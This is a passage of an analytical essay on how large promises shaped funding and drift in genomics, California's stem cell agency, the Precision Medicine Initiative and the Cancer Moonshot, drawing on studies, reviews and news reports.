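A program can also lose sight of its purpose without anyone restating the promise. The sociologist Robert Merton called this goal displacement, and his example was the official who follows rules for their own sake. In *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), Merton describes Bernt Balchen, a Norwegian who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole and wanted to become an American citizen. Applicants had to live in the United States for five years without a break. The authorities decided that Balchen's time in Antarctica broke his residence, even though he had gone there with an American expedition on a ship flying the American flag.

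Merton thought vested interests were only part of the explanation. Officials also take pride in their craft and build careers on doing it properly, so they come to care more about the rules than about what the rules are for. He was writing about government offices, but a scientist who has spent 20 years learning to sequence DNA may be just as attached to sequencing. Counting genomes is also much easier than measuring how much they have improved anyone's health.

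Genomics researchers have sometimes had a tool before they had a plan for using it. The geneticist Maynard Olson recalls in *A Behind-the-Scenes Story of Precision Medicine* that he and two colleagues met in October 2009 at a gathering of Illumina's scientific advisers. They could see that sequencing individuals' genomes would soon be practical, but worried that there was "no clear plan" to use it to improve medicine. One of them suggested a new classification of diseases, and their discussions led to an influential American report on precision medicine.

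This is not yet goal displacement. Many useful inventions were made before anyone had a clear use for them, and Olson and his colleagues were asking the right question. It would become goal displacement later if people kept paying for genomes without checking whether the genomes helped patients.

### From common disease to economic growth in England

Sturdy's 2025 study is the fullest account of how genomic promises changed. It follows scientific papers and policy documents in Britain, mainly England, from the 1990s onward. Sturdy says he wants to know what effects the promises had and how they changed as results came in, rather than to judge whether predictions came true.

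In the early 2000s, British officials expected genomics to transform the treatment of common diseases. Doctors would test patients' genes before choosing a drug, and companies would design new drugs around the genes that research uncovered. The discoveries would come from UK Biobank and six new "genetics knowledge parks." National Health Service (NHS) genetics clinics, which mostly saw families with rare disorders, also got more money in 2003, but mainly to handle the extra testing that officials expected.

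After the disappointing association studies, researchers first treated more detailed sequencing as the missing step. When sequencing also disappointed them, many began promising better understanding instead of better treatment. UK Biobank continued, and in 2021 the government was still promoting it as a source of new diagnostic tools, drugs and clinical trials.

In December 2012 the government announced the 100,000 Genomes Project, which would sequence the whole genomes of NHS patients, and initially set aside £100 million for it. The project concentrated on cancer and rare diseases, and its backers hardly mentioned other common disorders. They promised benefits to a narrower group of patients but did not postpone the date. They said that findings would reach patients "at the fastest possible pace," whereas the promises about common disease had usually lacked a date.

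The 100,000 Genomes Project had a deadline of 2017. *The UK's 100,000 Genomes Project* (Samuel and Farsides, 2017) draws on interviews, held about halfway through the project, with 20 people who worked for it or were connected with it. The project needed roughly 70,000 patients, and recruiting them often fell to busy hospital staff with other priorities. Cancer patients were especially hard to recruit. By early 2017 the project had sequenced just over 17,000 genomes and had analyzed far fewer. It reached 100,000 in December 2018.

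Some interviewees called the politicians' expectations overpromised or naive. Others thought the expectations gave them the push they needed to change a slow-moving health service, and some held both views. Samuel and Farsides did not compare the project with a less heavily promoted one, so nobody can tell from their interviews whether the pressure helped on balance. It is plausible that an impossible deadline got the work done sooner than a realistic one would have.

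The project's backers first emphasized cancer. In 2012 the government spoke of drugs and breakthroughs that experts predicted could significantly reduce early cancer deaths within a generation. Sturdy finds that genomics has since greatly improved the outlook for patients with some cancers but had a limited effect on treatment results overall. By 2017 officials were giving more attention to rare diseases. A separate study of 12,000 children with severe, unexplained developmental disorders had found a genetic diagnosis for about 40 percent of them. This was an impressive result, but the benefit most of these families could now expect was an explanation for the illness rather than a treatment.

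The government had always made economic promises alongside the medical ones, and these became more prominent. It set up a company, Genomics England, to run the project because a company could make deals more freely than the NHS. In 2014 Illumina signed a £78 million contract to do the sequencing and in turn invested about £160 million. The prime minister, David Cameron, wanted Britain to become "the world leader in this emerging industrial sector." According to Samuel and Farsides, officials hoped to double the country's 10 percent share of an £8 billion global market.

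These plans gave patients a new role. The NHS could offer companies access to a whole country's patients and their records, which few other health systems could. Researchers had once asked patients for permission to use their data for a particular purpose. They now asked to use it in any research, and later to contact the patients again about further studies. In 2017 a report by England's chief medical officer briefly suggested rethinking the principle that doctors in genetics should not steer their patients' decisions. The suggestion troubles Sturdy because clinical geneticists adopted the principle to prevent any return to eugenics.

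The table sets out how the main promise changed at each stage.

| Stage | Main promise | How it changed |
|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank, planned from about 1999 | Better prevention and treatment of common diseases | Starting point |
| After the first large association studies, 2007 | More detailed studies, then better understanding of disease | Called the next tool the missing step, then changed the benefit |
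| 100,000 Genomes Project, from 2012 | Rapid progress in cancer and rare diseases | Narrowed the beneficiaries |
| Plans for an NHS-wide service, about 2017 | Diagnosis of rare diseases | Narrowed the beneficiaries and changed the benefit |
| Industrial strategy, especially from 2011 | Investment, jobs and commercial use of patients' data | Changed the benefit |

The table simplifies the history. British officials were already talking about "health and wealth" in the early 2000s, when hopes for progress against common disease were highest, so the economic promise did not simply replace a medical promise that had failed.

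### Did the large claims license drift?

A promise licenses drift only if the work moved away from the mission that backers stated, the breadth of their claim made the move defensible, and a more modest claim would have prevented or exposed the move. A broken promise followed by a change of plan does not meet these conditions by itself.

British genomics may not have moved away from its mission. Clinton and Blair had promised a revolution in medicine, and diagnosing sick children is part of medicine. The turn to rare diseases left out most patients with common illnesses, but rare diseases together affect millions of people in Britain. The 100,000 Genomes Project was also a new program with its own openly stated case, so it doesn't count as drift.

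The clearest shift was away from the promise to save money. Sturdy's 2017 article explains that advocates of personalized medicine said genetic tests would help prevent illness and spare health services the cost of drugs that did not work. Instead, companies used genetics largely to develop new drugs for small groups of patients, and charged high prices for them. Research that might have saved money, such as finding new uses for old drugs, received less attention. Using genetic tests to prescribe older drugs such as warfarin more safely also made little progress. Doctors had good reason to hesitate, because the evidence that it helped was weak. Drug companies also did not want fewer patients to take their products.

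The breadth of the claims made all this easier to defend, because almost any research on human genes can serve a revolution in the "diagnosis, prevention, and treatment" of most diseases. When common disease received most of the attention, backers cited screening for cystic fibrosis and the leukemia drug imatinib as evidence that the larger promise was coming true, although both came from other lines of research. *Is Precision Medicine Possible?*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes American programs on related grounds. The promise of precision seems to require a complete list of genetic variants, and so open-ended projects with enormous samples, and nobody can say when such a project has collected enough.

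It is much harder to know what a modest claim would have changed. If UK Biobank's founders had promised that, by 2015, genetic tests would improve the treatment of three named common diseases in clinical trials, anyone could have checked in 2015, and ministers would have had to explain why the next program deserved money anyway. The 100,000 Genomes Project had a numerical target and a date, so everyone could see that it was late. But the target was a count of genomes, which the project could reach without making any patient healthier. A modest claim therefore has to be about the benefit itself to be useful.

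Even a claim of that kind might have changed little. The Wellcome Trust researchers had published the limits of their results in 2007, where ministers' advisers could read them. Governments led by both main parties wanted a large life sciences industry and thought the NHS could help build one. They would probably have pursued it whatever scientists had said about heart disease. A modest medical promise would have made the economic aims more obvious, but I doubt it would have stopped the governments.

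The main rival explanation is that researchers learned from disappointing results and rightly changed course. If so, they would have admitted the disappointment, moved to where the evidence was stronger, and cut back the work that had failed. They did admit it in their scientific papers, although official announcements mostly just stopped mentioning common disease. The move to rare diseases followed the evidence, because geneticists had kept finding the genes behind them. The move to cancer was less certain to succeed. Nobody cut back UK Biobank, but it has since helped companies choose drug targets, so keeping it was probably right.

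Learning therefore explains most of the shift from common to rare diseases, but not the economic aims, which came before the disappointing results. The case for licensing drift is strongest for the promised savings, because new cancer drugs could pass as the fulfillment of a promise that had also included cheaper care. Even there, the profits from new drugs probably mattered more than speeches did. Sturdy relies on published documents, which are good evidence of how officials justified their choices but not of what they would have done without the large promises.

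### The argument that failing ideas become entrenched

Some critics think the bigger problem is that research programs do not change course enough. Joyner, Paneth and Ioannidis, in *What Happens When Underperforming Big Ideas in Research Become Entrenched?* (2016), argued that American medical research had committed itself to the idea that knowledge of genes and cells, combined with information technology, would transform health. They took six of this idea's themes from Collins's 1999 lecture, including gene therapy and drugs chosen to suit a patient's genes, and added stem cell therapy and electronic health records.

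They judged that the approach had largely failed. In one randomized trial of patients with advanced cancer, drugs matched to the tumors' molecular profiles did not delay the disease's progression any longer than ordinary treatment did. Another trial had so far assigned only 2.5 percent of the patients it screened to a matched drug, though they expected that share to rise. The government had paid $34 billion to encourage electronic records, without setting clear targets for better health or lower costs. They wrote that none of the big ideas had measurably affected death rates, illness or life expectancy in the United States.

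Joyner and colleagues blamed incentives for the persistence of these ideas. Scientists go where the money and recognition are, and reviewers penalize those who try to leave their specialty. Researchers then judge their field by publications, citations and prizes, which they produce themselves. This resembles what Merton called goal displacement. Between 1974 and 2014, the yearly number of medical papers identified with the word "genome" rose from 2,705 to 60,246, or from about 1 percent of all papers to 5 percent. This growth is strong evidence that the field was popular, but it doesn't show that the field was failing, because a successful field would also have grown.

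Their test of success was very demanding, since even a cure for a rare disease would barely affect national death rates. One of their examples is also out of date. They wrote that nobody had produced a targeted treatment for sickle cell anemia 60 years after the discovery of its genetic cause. In 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, which edits a patient's own blood stem cells so that they make more of the form of hemoglobin found before birth. Genome-wide association studies had helped identify the gene it targets. But Casgevy costs about $2 million per patient in the United States, so it also fits Sturdy's account of expensive treatments for small groups.

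### How much NIH money goes to genomics

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of NIH money that has gone to genomics over time. In 1990, the genome program received just under 1 percent of the agency's budget. For 2016, Joyner and colleagues linked about $15 billion of the $26 billion that NIH gave to outside researchers, or 58 percent, to what they called the dominant story. In 2020, Richard Cooper and Nigel Paneth wrote in *Will Precision Medicine Lead to a Healthier Population?* (Issues in Science and Technology) that genomics-related research accounted for "roughly half" of NIH's resources.

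The 1990 figure of 1 percent of the budget covers a single program, so comparing it with the 2016 figure of more than half would overstate the growth of genomics. The 2016 figure comes from search terms that included "gene," "stem cells" and "regenerative medicine," so it would count a laboratory studying how one gene affects the growth of heart muscle, whether or not anyone there had promised precision medicine. The $313 million in grants that Kirschstein's staff counted suggests that a similar search in the 1980s would also have found far more than the genome program.

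NIH's records do not settle the question. *Genomics Research*, a 2008 survey of public funding around the world, found that only two NIH institutes tracked their genomics spending. They reported very different figures for genomics as a share of genetics, probably in part because they defined genomics differently. NIH tracked genetics as a whole, but had no central definition of it.

Public health researchers Ronald Bayer and Sandro Galea calculated that NIH support for research areas with "gene," "genome" or "genetic" in their names was about 50 percent higher than for areas with "prevention" in theirs, according to the limbic, a medical news site. This comparison is also rough, because NIH counts many projects in more than one area. Genomics' share of the money has almost certainly risen since 1990, but the available figures cannot show by how much.

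### The replies

The 2016 article drew letters, and *Underperforming Big Ideas in Biomedical Research-Reply* (2017) answered them. Cosmos' *Big ideas, small returns from translational medicine* (2017) was milder than the article, suggesting that the big ideas might still deliver but that other ideas deserved a chance.

Cooper and Paneth made the case again at greater length, pointing out that the age-adjusted American death rate from coronary heart disease had fallen by more than 75 percent since 1968. Better diets, cheap drugs for blood pressure and cholesterol, and improved emergency care had lowered it with little help from genomics. They quoted Harold Varmus, a former director of the National Cancer Institute, as saying that "genomics is a way to do science, not medicine," but conceded that genomics had transformed the study of infectious disease and aided some cancer treatments.

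Cooper and Paneth's main example of entrenchment was the long search for diabetes genes among the Pima people of Arizona. Farmers upstream had diverted the Pima's river around 1900, and the Pima came to depend on high-calorie government food. Half of them eventually developed diabetes. By Cooper and Paneth's account, NIH researchers in Phoenix spent five decades looking for a special genetic cause, and found none of importance, before the community ended the collaboration and began its own prevention campaigns. They compare this to the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. The comparison goes too far, because the Phoenix researchers also took part in the Diabetes Prevention Program, a large trial that showed how well weight loss prevents the disease.

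Two epidemiologists responded in *Precision Medicine and Individual Health*, also in Issues in Science and Technology, and both largely agreed with the critics. One, at Drexel University, cited a trial in Peru in which replacing ordinary salt with potassium-enriched salt halved the number of new cases of high blood pressure, but added that measures for whole populations are hard to study. It is easier, the epidemiologist argued, to look for a gene, even without success, than to find a society without racism to use as a comparison. The other, at McGill University, blamed profit, since genomics brings universities patents and sells expensive equipment.

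Difficulty and profit could each keep genomics funded even if nobody overpromised. But the exchange is a poor test of the critics' case because neither respondent defended the field. A defender could have cited the use of genomics to diagnose rare diseases, or the evidence that drugs with genetic support are more likely to succeed.

Joyner and colleagues proposed that independent assessors with no stake in a field regularly check whether programs that promise specific results have delivered them, at what cost and for how many people. They also proposed that NIH close the programs that have not delivered, help their scientists move to other work, and spend more on basic research that promises no specific results. Some of the $15 billion they criticized probably paid for such basic research, so NIH would first have to separate the projects that had promised cures from those that had promised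 only new knowledge.

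## Later programs that promised cures: stem cells, precision medicine and the Cancer Moonshot

Independent assessors like those Joyner and colleagues proposed could have quickly judged whether some promises had been kept, but would have had no way to judge others. Between 2004 and 2022, backers of three large American programs promised cures or something close to them. California's voters gave the state's stem cell agency a second, larger sum before regulators had approved any therapy whose clinical trials the agency had funded. The Precision Medicine Initiative had a target that anyone could check by counting, and it lost most of its budget as it approached that target. The Cancer Moonshot set a goal that the country might reach even without the program.

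### California's voters and the promise of cures

Stem cells can copy themselves and turn into more specialized cells. Adult stem cells, such as those in bone marrow that make blood, usually produce only the cells of their own tissue. Embryonic stem cells, which come from embryos a few days old, are pluripotent, meaning they can become almost any tissue. Researchers first grew human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Because extracting them destroys the embryo, many people objected to funding the work with taxes. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine* (2013).

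Californian supporters of the research responded with Proposition 71, a ballot measure that let the state borrow $3 billion, mostly to spend on stem cell research over about ten years. A Palo Alto real estate developer whose son had an incurable illness led the campaign. In November 2004, 59 percent of voters approved the measure, which created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM).

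The measure, printed in the state's *Text of Proposed Laws*, names cancer, diabetes, heart disease, Alzheimer's and several other conditions, and refers to more than 70 others. It stated that about half of California's families had, or would have, a member with a serious condition that "could potentially be treated or cured with stem cell therapies." This was an estimate of how many families illness would affect, and it gave voters no indication of how likely a treatment was or when one might arrive.

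The advertisements were bolder. Irving Weissman, a Stanford stem cell scientist, told voters that "the chances for diseases to be cured from stem-cell research are high," according to News & Review's *Stem-cell wonderland*. The actor Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's disease, asked them to vote yes "and save the life of someone you love," as quoted in BioEdge's *Remembering Proposition 71*, a newsletter article critical of the campaign.

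Weissman's claim might have been fair for the blood, because doctors had been curing some leukemias with bone marrow transplants for decades. But the campaign was mainly about embryonic stem cells, and nobody had yet treated a patient with cells grown from them. Fox's line was an overpromise, since someone ill in 2004 would have needed a treatment that scientists had not yet tested in people.

The campaign's claim of urgency had a better basis. Supporters said the state had to fund the research because the federal government would not, and this was true for most embryonic stem cell research. The claim also depended on a particular federal policy, so people could tell when it no longer applied, unlike a general warning that time is short.

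The measure's funding arrangement also encouraged large promises. California's campaigners had to persuade voters only once, whereas the Human Genome Project's leaders had to ask Congress for money every year. Once the measure passed, neither the legislature nor the governor could divert the funds, and CIRM's supporters did not have to seek voters' approval again for 16 years.

### The projected savings

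The campaign also promised that the research would pay for itself. It hired Laurence Baker, a health economist at Stanford, and Bruce Deal of the consulting firm Analysis Group to estimate the effect on the state's budget. Baker and Deal (2004), in *Economic Impact Analysis*, put the cost of the bonds at $5.4 billion with interest and the benefits at $6.4 billion to $12.6 billion over 35 years. They added up four sources of money, in billions of dollars:

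| Source | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes from the program's own spending | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Taxes from growth in California's biotechnology industry | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Lower state spending on health care | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Royalties | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Total | 6.4 | 12.6 |

Baker and Deal described this as a return of 120 to 236 percent, meaning that the state would get back between $1.20 and $2.36 for each dollar it spent. In the low estimate, more than half of the money would come from cheaper health care. Without that, the state would recover only about $3 billion of its $5.4 billion, so the promised profit depended on the medical benefits.

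To estimate the health savings, Baker and Deal assumed that new therapies would cut the cost of treating six conditions, including stroke, Parkinson's and Alzheimer's, by 1 or 2 percent. They called this modest, but even a 1 percent saving would have required at least one widely used therapy that cost less than the care it replaced. The headline range left out the possibility that no such therapy would emerge. The campaign's most striking figure, a return of more than seven times the cost, was based on assumed savings of 10 percent.

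Baker and Deal acknowledged much of this. They wrote that the success of the therapies was "in most cases yet to be demonstrated," and that new research doesn't always reduce costs. They also warned that they had not yet adjusted for inflation or for the lower value of money received far in the future. Voters who saw only the headline figures would have missed these warnings.

The California Legislative Analyst's Office (2004), which advises the legislature on budgets, gave voters a more cautious estimate. It put the cost at about $6 billion and called the likelihood and size of any indirect savings "unknown." The official voter guide summarized this analysis, so the state disclosed the uncertainty, but the campaign had far more opportunities to repeat its own numbers.

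Critics of the royalty estimate soon discovered that the law did not include its figures, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Stem cell's shell game?*. Richard Gilbert found in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that the state would probably make very little money from the research. He thought the research could still benefit Californians, the Center for Genetics and Society reported.

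In 2019 University of Southern California researchers Dan Wei and Adam Rose credited CIRM with $641.3 million in additional state and local taxes and more than 56,000 jobs, according to the California Stem Cell Report (2019), a newsletter by the retired journalist David Jensen. The tax figure is about a tenth of Baker and Deal's low estimate, although their forecast period had another 20 years left. Wei and Rose also reported $10.7 billion in additional sales, which, like Battelle's total for the genome project, measures economic activity rather than benefit.

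That October, another team at the same university estimated that CIRM-supported work could bring nearly $900 billion in "health dividends" by 2050 if it led to treatments for diseases such as diabetes. CIRM had commissioned the study, and its supporters would ask voters for more money a year later. Jensen suggested a much lower figure in his headline, *California Stem Cell Health Dividends: A Whopping $900 Billion? Maybe Only $175 Billion?* (2019).

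### How the agency's work changed

Lawsuits held up most of CIRM's money for more than a year. By the time the agency was fully operating, the reasons for concentrating on embryonic stem cells had begun to weaken. In 2006 and 2007, scientists showed they could reprogram ordinary adult cells into cells that closely resemble embryonic ones. In March 2009 President Obama lifted Bush's restriction, and by August 2012 NIH had approved 178 embryonic cell lines for federal funding, which mostly closed the gap that Proposition 71 was supposed to fill.

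CIRM broadened its work. In 2010 a panel of outside scientists and industry representatives encouraged it to concentrate more on getting treatments to patients. Around the same time, a hostile editorial that the Center for Genetics and Society republished as *California's Proposition 71 Failure* accused CIRM of diverting funds from embryonic stem cells, and presented this as an admission that the original idea had failed. The shift was at least as much a response to better alternatives, such as reprogrammed adult cells. The Institute of Medicine pointed out that in 2004 there had been little sign that reprogramming would work.

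By 2026 the agency's grants covered far more than the campaign had emphasized. In March, CIRM (2026) announced awards for three clinical trials. One will test a gene therapy for Pitt-Hopkins syndrome, a rare developmental disorder, and another concerns mucopolysaccharidosis I, a rare inherited disease. The third, which is closest to what voters heard about in 2004, will use retinal cells grown from patients' own reprogrammed cells to treat a form of blindness. CIRM also supports work on CAR T-cell therapy, in which scientists alter a patient's T-cells, which are immune cells rather than stem cells, so that they attack cancer, according to an article on CIRM's blog (2026).

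### The 2012 review

CIRM asked the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, to assess its performance. After a 17-month review that cost $700,000, the institute concluded that the program had "achieved many notable results" but needed sweeping changes in how it was run, according to the California Stem Cell Report's *IOM Recommends Sweeping Changes at California Stem Cell Agency* (2012).

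The reviewers were most concerned about conflicts of interest. Proposition 71 had given university officials many of the seats on the 29-member board that approved grants, and 13 members came from institutions that received CIRM's money. Chang (2012) reported in *California stem cell agency needs overhaul* that the reviewers found "significant deficiencies" in how the agency distributed research funds. They wanted the board to stop voting on individual grants. According to the Genetic Literacy Project, CIRM proposed a smaller change, in which those 13 members would abstain from the votes but could still join the discussion.

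Both sides could cite the review, but it is weak evidence about the promised cures, because an agency can choose its grants carefully and still be decades away from delivering them. The reviewers examined CIRM's priorities and procedures. They were not asked to judge whether voters had been wise to approve the measure or to evaluate the agency's scientific contributions in detail.

*Lofty promises, limited results*, a *San Francisco Chronicle* investigation by Allday and Palomino (2018), compared the campaign's claims with the results after 14 years and $3 billion. It found no federally approved therapy that had come from CIRM's research, and no sign of the promised financial windfall. According to an extract published by the California Center for Jobs and the Economy, most of the grants had gone to basic research, training and laboratories rather than clinical trials. Much of that spending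 was sensible, because scientists had to understand the cells before they could safely put them into people, but it was not what the advertisements had led voters to expect.

### Proposition 14 and the first approved treatment

In November 2020 CIRM's supporters asked voters for another $5.5 billion through Proposition 14, because the money from the first bonds had nearly run out. It passed with 51 percent of the vote, down from 59 percent in 2004. In the official voter guide, two doctors, Fortanasce and Baggot, objected in *Argument Against Proposition 14* that "only a few" approved therapies had resulted from the first $3 billion. Even that count was generous, because no therapy that CIRM had financed through clinical trials had yet been approved. The doctors may have been counting drugs that CIRM had supported only in early research.

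On March 26, 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Kresladi, a gene therapy whose trial the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) had helped fund. It treats a severe immune disorder called LAD-1. Children with the disorder suffer almost constant infections and often die young. Doctors take blood-forming stem cells from the child, add a working copy of the faulty gene and return the cells to the body. Capitol Weekly's *CIRM gets first approval of a one-and-done gene therapy* describes three siblings who received the treatment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 and now lead normal lives. CIRM contributed $5.9 million to the trial.

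LAD-1 affects about one person in a million, and Kresladi has perhaps several hundred potential patients worldwide. It will probably cost millions of dollars per patient. For children with LAD-1, it is as close to a cure as anything the campaign described, but it does almost nothing for the half of California's families that the measure's drafters had in mind.

CIRM hoped for a second approval in 2026, for a Duchenne muscular dystrophy cell therapy developed by Capricor Therapeutics, in which it had invested $3.4 million. In November the FDA rejected the therapy for the second time and accused the company of "serious data integrity violations" in its main study (Wu, 2026, *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*).

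Dividing CIRM's $8.5 billion, or about $12 billion with interest, by one approved therapy would be misleading, because much of the second bond is unspent and some of the 119 clinical trials CIRM has supported may yet succeed. The first approval took 21 years, which is not unusual by Rosenberg and Willard's estimate of 25 years or more. But people who knew in 2004 that therapies take this long should not have suggested that a yes vote would save a relative.

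### Did the stem cell promises license drift?

The first condition of the three-condition test for licensing drift is that the work has moved away from its stated mission. Embryonic stem cells were only a means of curing disease, so the switch to other methods did not meet this condition. The focus on rare diseases is a stronger case. The campaign spoke mostly of common illnesses, while CIRM's one approved therapy and several of its recent trials are for very rare ones. But the shift is only partial, since CIRM still funds research on heart disease, cancer and Parkinson's, and treatments for rare single-gene diseases may have reached the clinic first because those diseases are easier to treat.

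The second condition, a promise broad enough to defend the move, clearly holds. The drafters gave priority to pluripotent cells and partly specialized progenitor cells, but they also let CIRM fund any other "vital research opportunity" if two-thirds of the voting members of its grant review group recommended it. CIRM's stated purpose was to cure "major diseases, injuries, and orphan diseases" (rare diseases). With a mission this broad, it could defend almost any medical research that involved cells or genes. It can justify Kresladi more easily, since the therapy relies on blood-forming stem cells.

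The third condition probably fails, since a more modest claim would have changed little. If the campaign had promised to have therapies for diabetes, Parkinson's and spinal cord injury in late-stage trials by 2015, voters in 2020 could have seen that CIRM had missed the target, and its supporters would have had to explain why. But the *Chronicle* had already publicized the lack of approved therapies, and a narrow majority approved the new bonds anyway. The scientific reasons for changing course would also have been the same.

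There is therefore a strong case that CIRM was oversold, but only a weak one that the law's broad wording let it drift from its purpose. CIRM changed mainly because the science and federal policy did, and it made the changes in public. The broad wording did mean that CIRM didn't have to go back to the voters in 2009, when the main reason for a separate state program disappeared. A narrower law, tied to the federal restriction, would have forced it to do so.

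CIRM has recently begun to judge its grants more strictly against its goals. In September 2026 its board declined to fund a $12 million trial of a prenatal treatment for Fanconi anemia, another very rare disease, although scientific reviewers had scored the proposal 90 out of 100. *New Era at the $12 Billion California Stem Cell Agency* (Jensen, 2026) reports that CIRM's staff argued that a scientifically compelling trial was not necessarily enough reason to invest. Scientists had already complained that CIRM was pushing aside "good science," according to *A California Question* (Jensen, 2026). They may be right in particular cases, but an agency is less likely to lose sight of its stated goals if it asks each project to serve them.

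CIRM will probably have to ask voters for money again. It approved a research budget of $662 million in 2026, the largest in its history, and its money will run out within a few years. A separate $7.5 billion bond for scientific research goes before voters in early 2028, according to KQED's *$7.5B California Science Agency Plan Free From Trump's Influence*. An earlier, larger version of that plan did not guarantee CIRM any funding.

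### Precision medicine and a million volunteers

As Sturdy explains, precision medicine, also called personalized medicine, usually means using tests to identify people at high risk of a disease or likely to benefit from a particular drug. In his January 2015 State of the Union address, Obama announced a Precision Medicine Initiative that would "bring us closer to curing diseases like cancer and diabetes" and give Americans personalized information about their health. He asked Congress for $215 million for the first year.

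"Closer" is a cautious word, and no date came with it, so it is hard to say what would have counted as failure. But the initiative's largest part, which NIH named the All of Us Research Program, had the measurable goal of recruiting at least a million people, representing the whole country, who would share their medical records and DNA with researchers. Genome-wide association studies had shown why researchers needed so many participants.

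National enrollment opened in 2018. Francis Collins, by then the director of NIH, invited people to help "pioneer the next era of medicine," as quoted in the newsletter Salisbury's Take. By 2026 the program had enrolled more than 888,000 people and made data from 747,000 of them available, according to NIH's *Funding and Research Partnerships*. More than 25,000 researchers use the data and have published over 1,600 papers. NIH calls it the largest database in the world that combines genomes with electronic health records.

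The medical results are at an earlier stage. Researchers used the data to help develop a test of inherited risk for eight cardiovascular conditions and a model for prostate cancer screening that is now in a trial of 5,000 veterans, according to The Next Web (2026). The program has also returned more than 733,000 personalized DNA results to participants, which partly fulfills Obama's promise of information. Nobody has yet shown that any of this prevents illness, or that the cardiovascular test is more useful to doctors than earlier ones were.

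All of Us has kept its original purpose of collecting data for other researchers. NIH now accurately describes it as a "platform" that supports research across the agency, which is also a promise that NIH can hardly fail to keep.

The budget for All of Us fell sharply just as its data became widely useful. The program received $541 million in fiscal 2023. The next year it received $357 million, a 34 percent cut that slowed recruitment and delayed the enrollment of children, according to Healthcare Innovation's *All of Us Research Program Funding Drops 34 Percent* (2024). NIH expects the program to receive $122 million in fiscal 2027, nearly 80 percent less than in 2023.

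Congress scheduled these cuts in 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act gave the program extra money for ten years and fixed the amount for each year. The cuts are therefore not evidence that Congress examined the results and found them disappointing. The extra money peaked at $419 million in 2023, fell to $31 million in 2026 and then ended. The regular appropriation stayed at about $122 million; Healthcare Innovation's *With Funding Uncertain, All of Us Program Eyes Revisions, New Income Sources* indicates this for the first cut. Congress could have replaced the lost money but did not. In June 2026 a coalition of universities, companies and patient organizations asked it to do so in a letter, *Dedicated FY 2027 funding for the All of Us Research Program* (2026).

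Other parts of NIH and two other federal agencies contributed about $106 million to All of Us in fiscal 2026, mostly for studies that suit their own needs. This keeps the database in use and suggests that scientists who know the program well think it is worth paying for. But if All of Us comes to depend on such contributions, its research may drift toward the priorities of whoever pays.

### The Cancer Moonshot

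In January 2016 Obama put Vice President Joe Biden in charge of a new effort to make America "the country that cures cancer once and for all." The Cancer Moonshot, as the effort was called, had the more restrained official aim of making a decade's worth of progress in preventing, diagnosing and treating cancer within five years. The Cures Act provided $1.8 billion for it over seven years.

The Cancer Moonshot promised "a decade's worth of progress in five years" without saying how progress would be measured. This could have meant that the death rate would fall twice as fast as before, or that twice as many new drugs would be approved each year. The National Cancer Institute's page *The Cancer Moonshot*, now written largely in the past tense, credits the program with 250 research projects and more than 70 programs and research groups. Most of the accomplishments it lists are networks, databases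 and studies, such as an atlas of how tumors develop. These may be valuable, but the list does not show whether they amount to a decade's worth of progress.

In February 2022 Biden, now president, relaunched the Moonshot with the measurable target of cutting the country's cancer death rate by at least half in 25 years, which would prevent more than four million deaths. The Cancer Letter's *NCI starts to unpack Biden's Moonshot 2.0 goal* quotes Ned Sharpless, the director of the National Cancer Institute, telling his advisers that this was "a very achievable step, given that cancer mortality has declined substantially since the 1990s." He thought researchers could continue and even accelerate the decline.

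Sharpless gave an honest reason to believe that the country could meet the target, but the same reason makes it hard to credit the Moonshot for meeting it.

### Why a falling death rate is hard to credit to a program

The American cancer death rate fell by 34 percent between 1991 and 2023, according to the American Association for Cancer Research, which attributes most of the decline to less smoking, along with screening and better treatment. That is an average of about 1.3 percent a year. At the same pace, the rate would fall by another 28 percent in the 25 years after 2022, even without a new program. To halve in that time, it would have to fall by about 2.7 percent a year, roughly twice the average.

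Meeting the target therefore required a real improvement on the long-term trend, but more than half of the promised decline was likely to happen anyway. More than half of the four million deaths were also likely to be prevented anyway. Suppose that 600,000 people a year would die of cancer if the rate stayed at its 2022 level, ignoring population growth and aging. Halving the rate steadily over 25 years would then prevent about 4.2 million deaths, and continuing the old trend would prevent about 2.2 million of them. The White House's figure makes sense only if it compares the target with a death rate that stops falling, which nobody expected.

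Even a faster decline in the cancer death rate would not prove that the Moonshot had worked. People who quit smoking in the 1990s are still avoiding lung cancer today, and most new drugs take many years to get from the laboratory to patients. AACR notes that deaths from lung cancer had already begun to fall faster because of better treatment and earlier detection. If the overall death rate falls by 2 percent a year in the 2030s, supporters could credit the Moonshot, while skeptics could credit drugs that companies were testing before it began.

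The program could have chosen targets whose results would be easier to attribute to it. For example, it could have promised that deaths from a few childhood cancers it focused on would fall faster than deaths from similar cancers outside its focus. That comparison would be imperfect, because researchers tend to choose cancers on which they expect progress, but far better than a single national trend.

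The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing the American Cancer Society's annual statistics, reported that cancer deaths continued to decline through 2023 and that seven in ten patients now survive at least five years, compared with half in the mid-1970s. But 2023 was only a year after the Moonshot's relaunch, too early to judge its effect. Survival rates also rise when doctors find cancers earlier, even if patients do not live any longer.

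When Biden left office in January 2025, the White House (2025) listed "tremendous progress," including more than 125 government actions and commitments from more than 250 companies and other organizations, which are counts of activity. The National Cancer Institute's budget proposal for 2026 still cited the target as a reason to increase the institute's funding.

*How Trump Crushed Cancer Research* (Muyl and Lydgate, 2025) describes a field that had generous federal funding before Donald Trump returned to office and was sharply disrupted afterward. According to an openly partisan memo on the Senate Finance Committee's website, the government fired more than 1,200 NIH employees in 2025, including more than 200 at the National Cancer Institute. The Moonshot's money from the Cures Act had run out in 2023, and by 2026 the program no longer had White House support. The cancer death rate will probably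 keep falling for some years anyway, which is another sign that it is a poor measure of the program.

### Which promises people could check

| Promise | Could people check it? | Result by late 2026 | Funding afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRM: cures for conditions affecting half of families | No, because it had no date | One approved therapy, for a very rare disease | Voters added $5.5 billion in 2020 |
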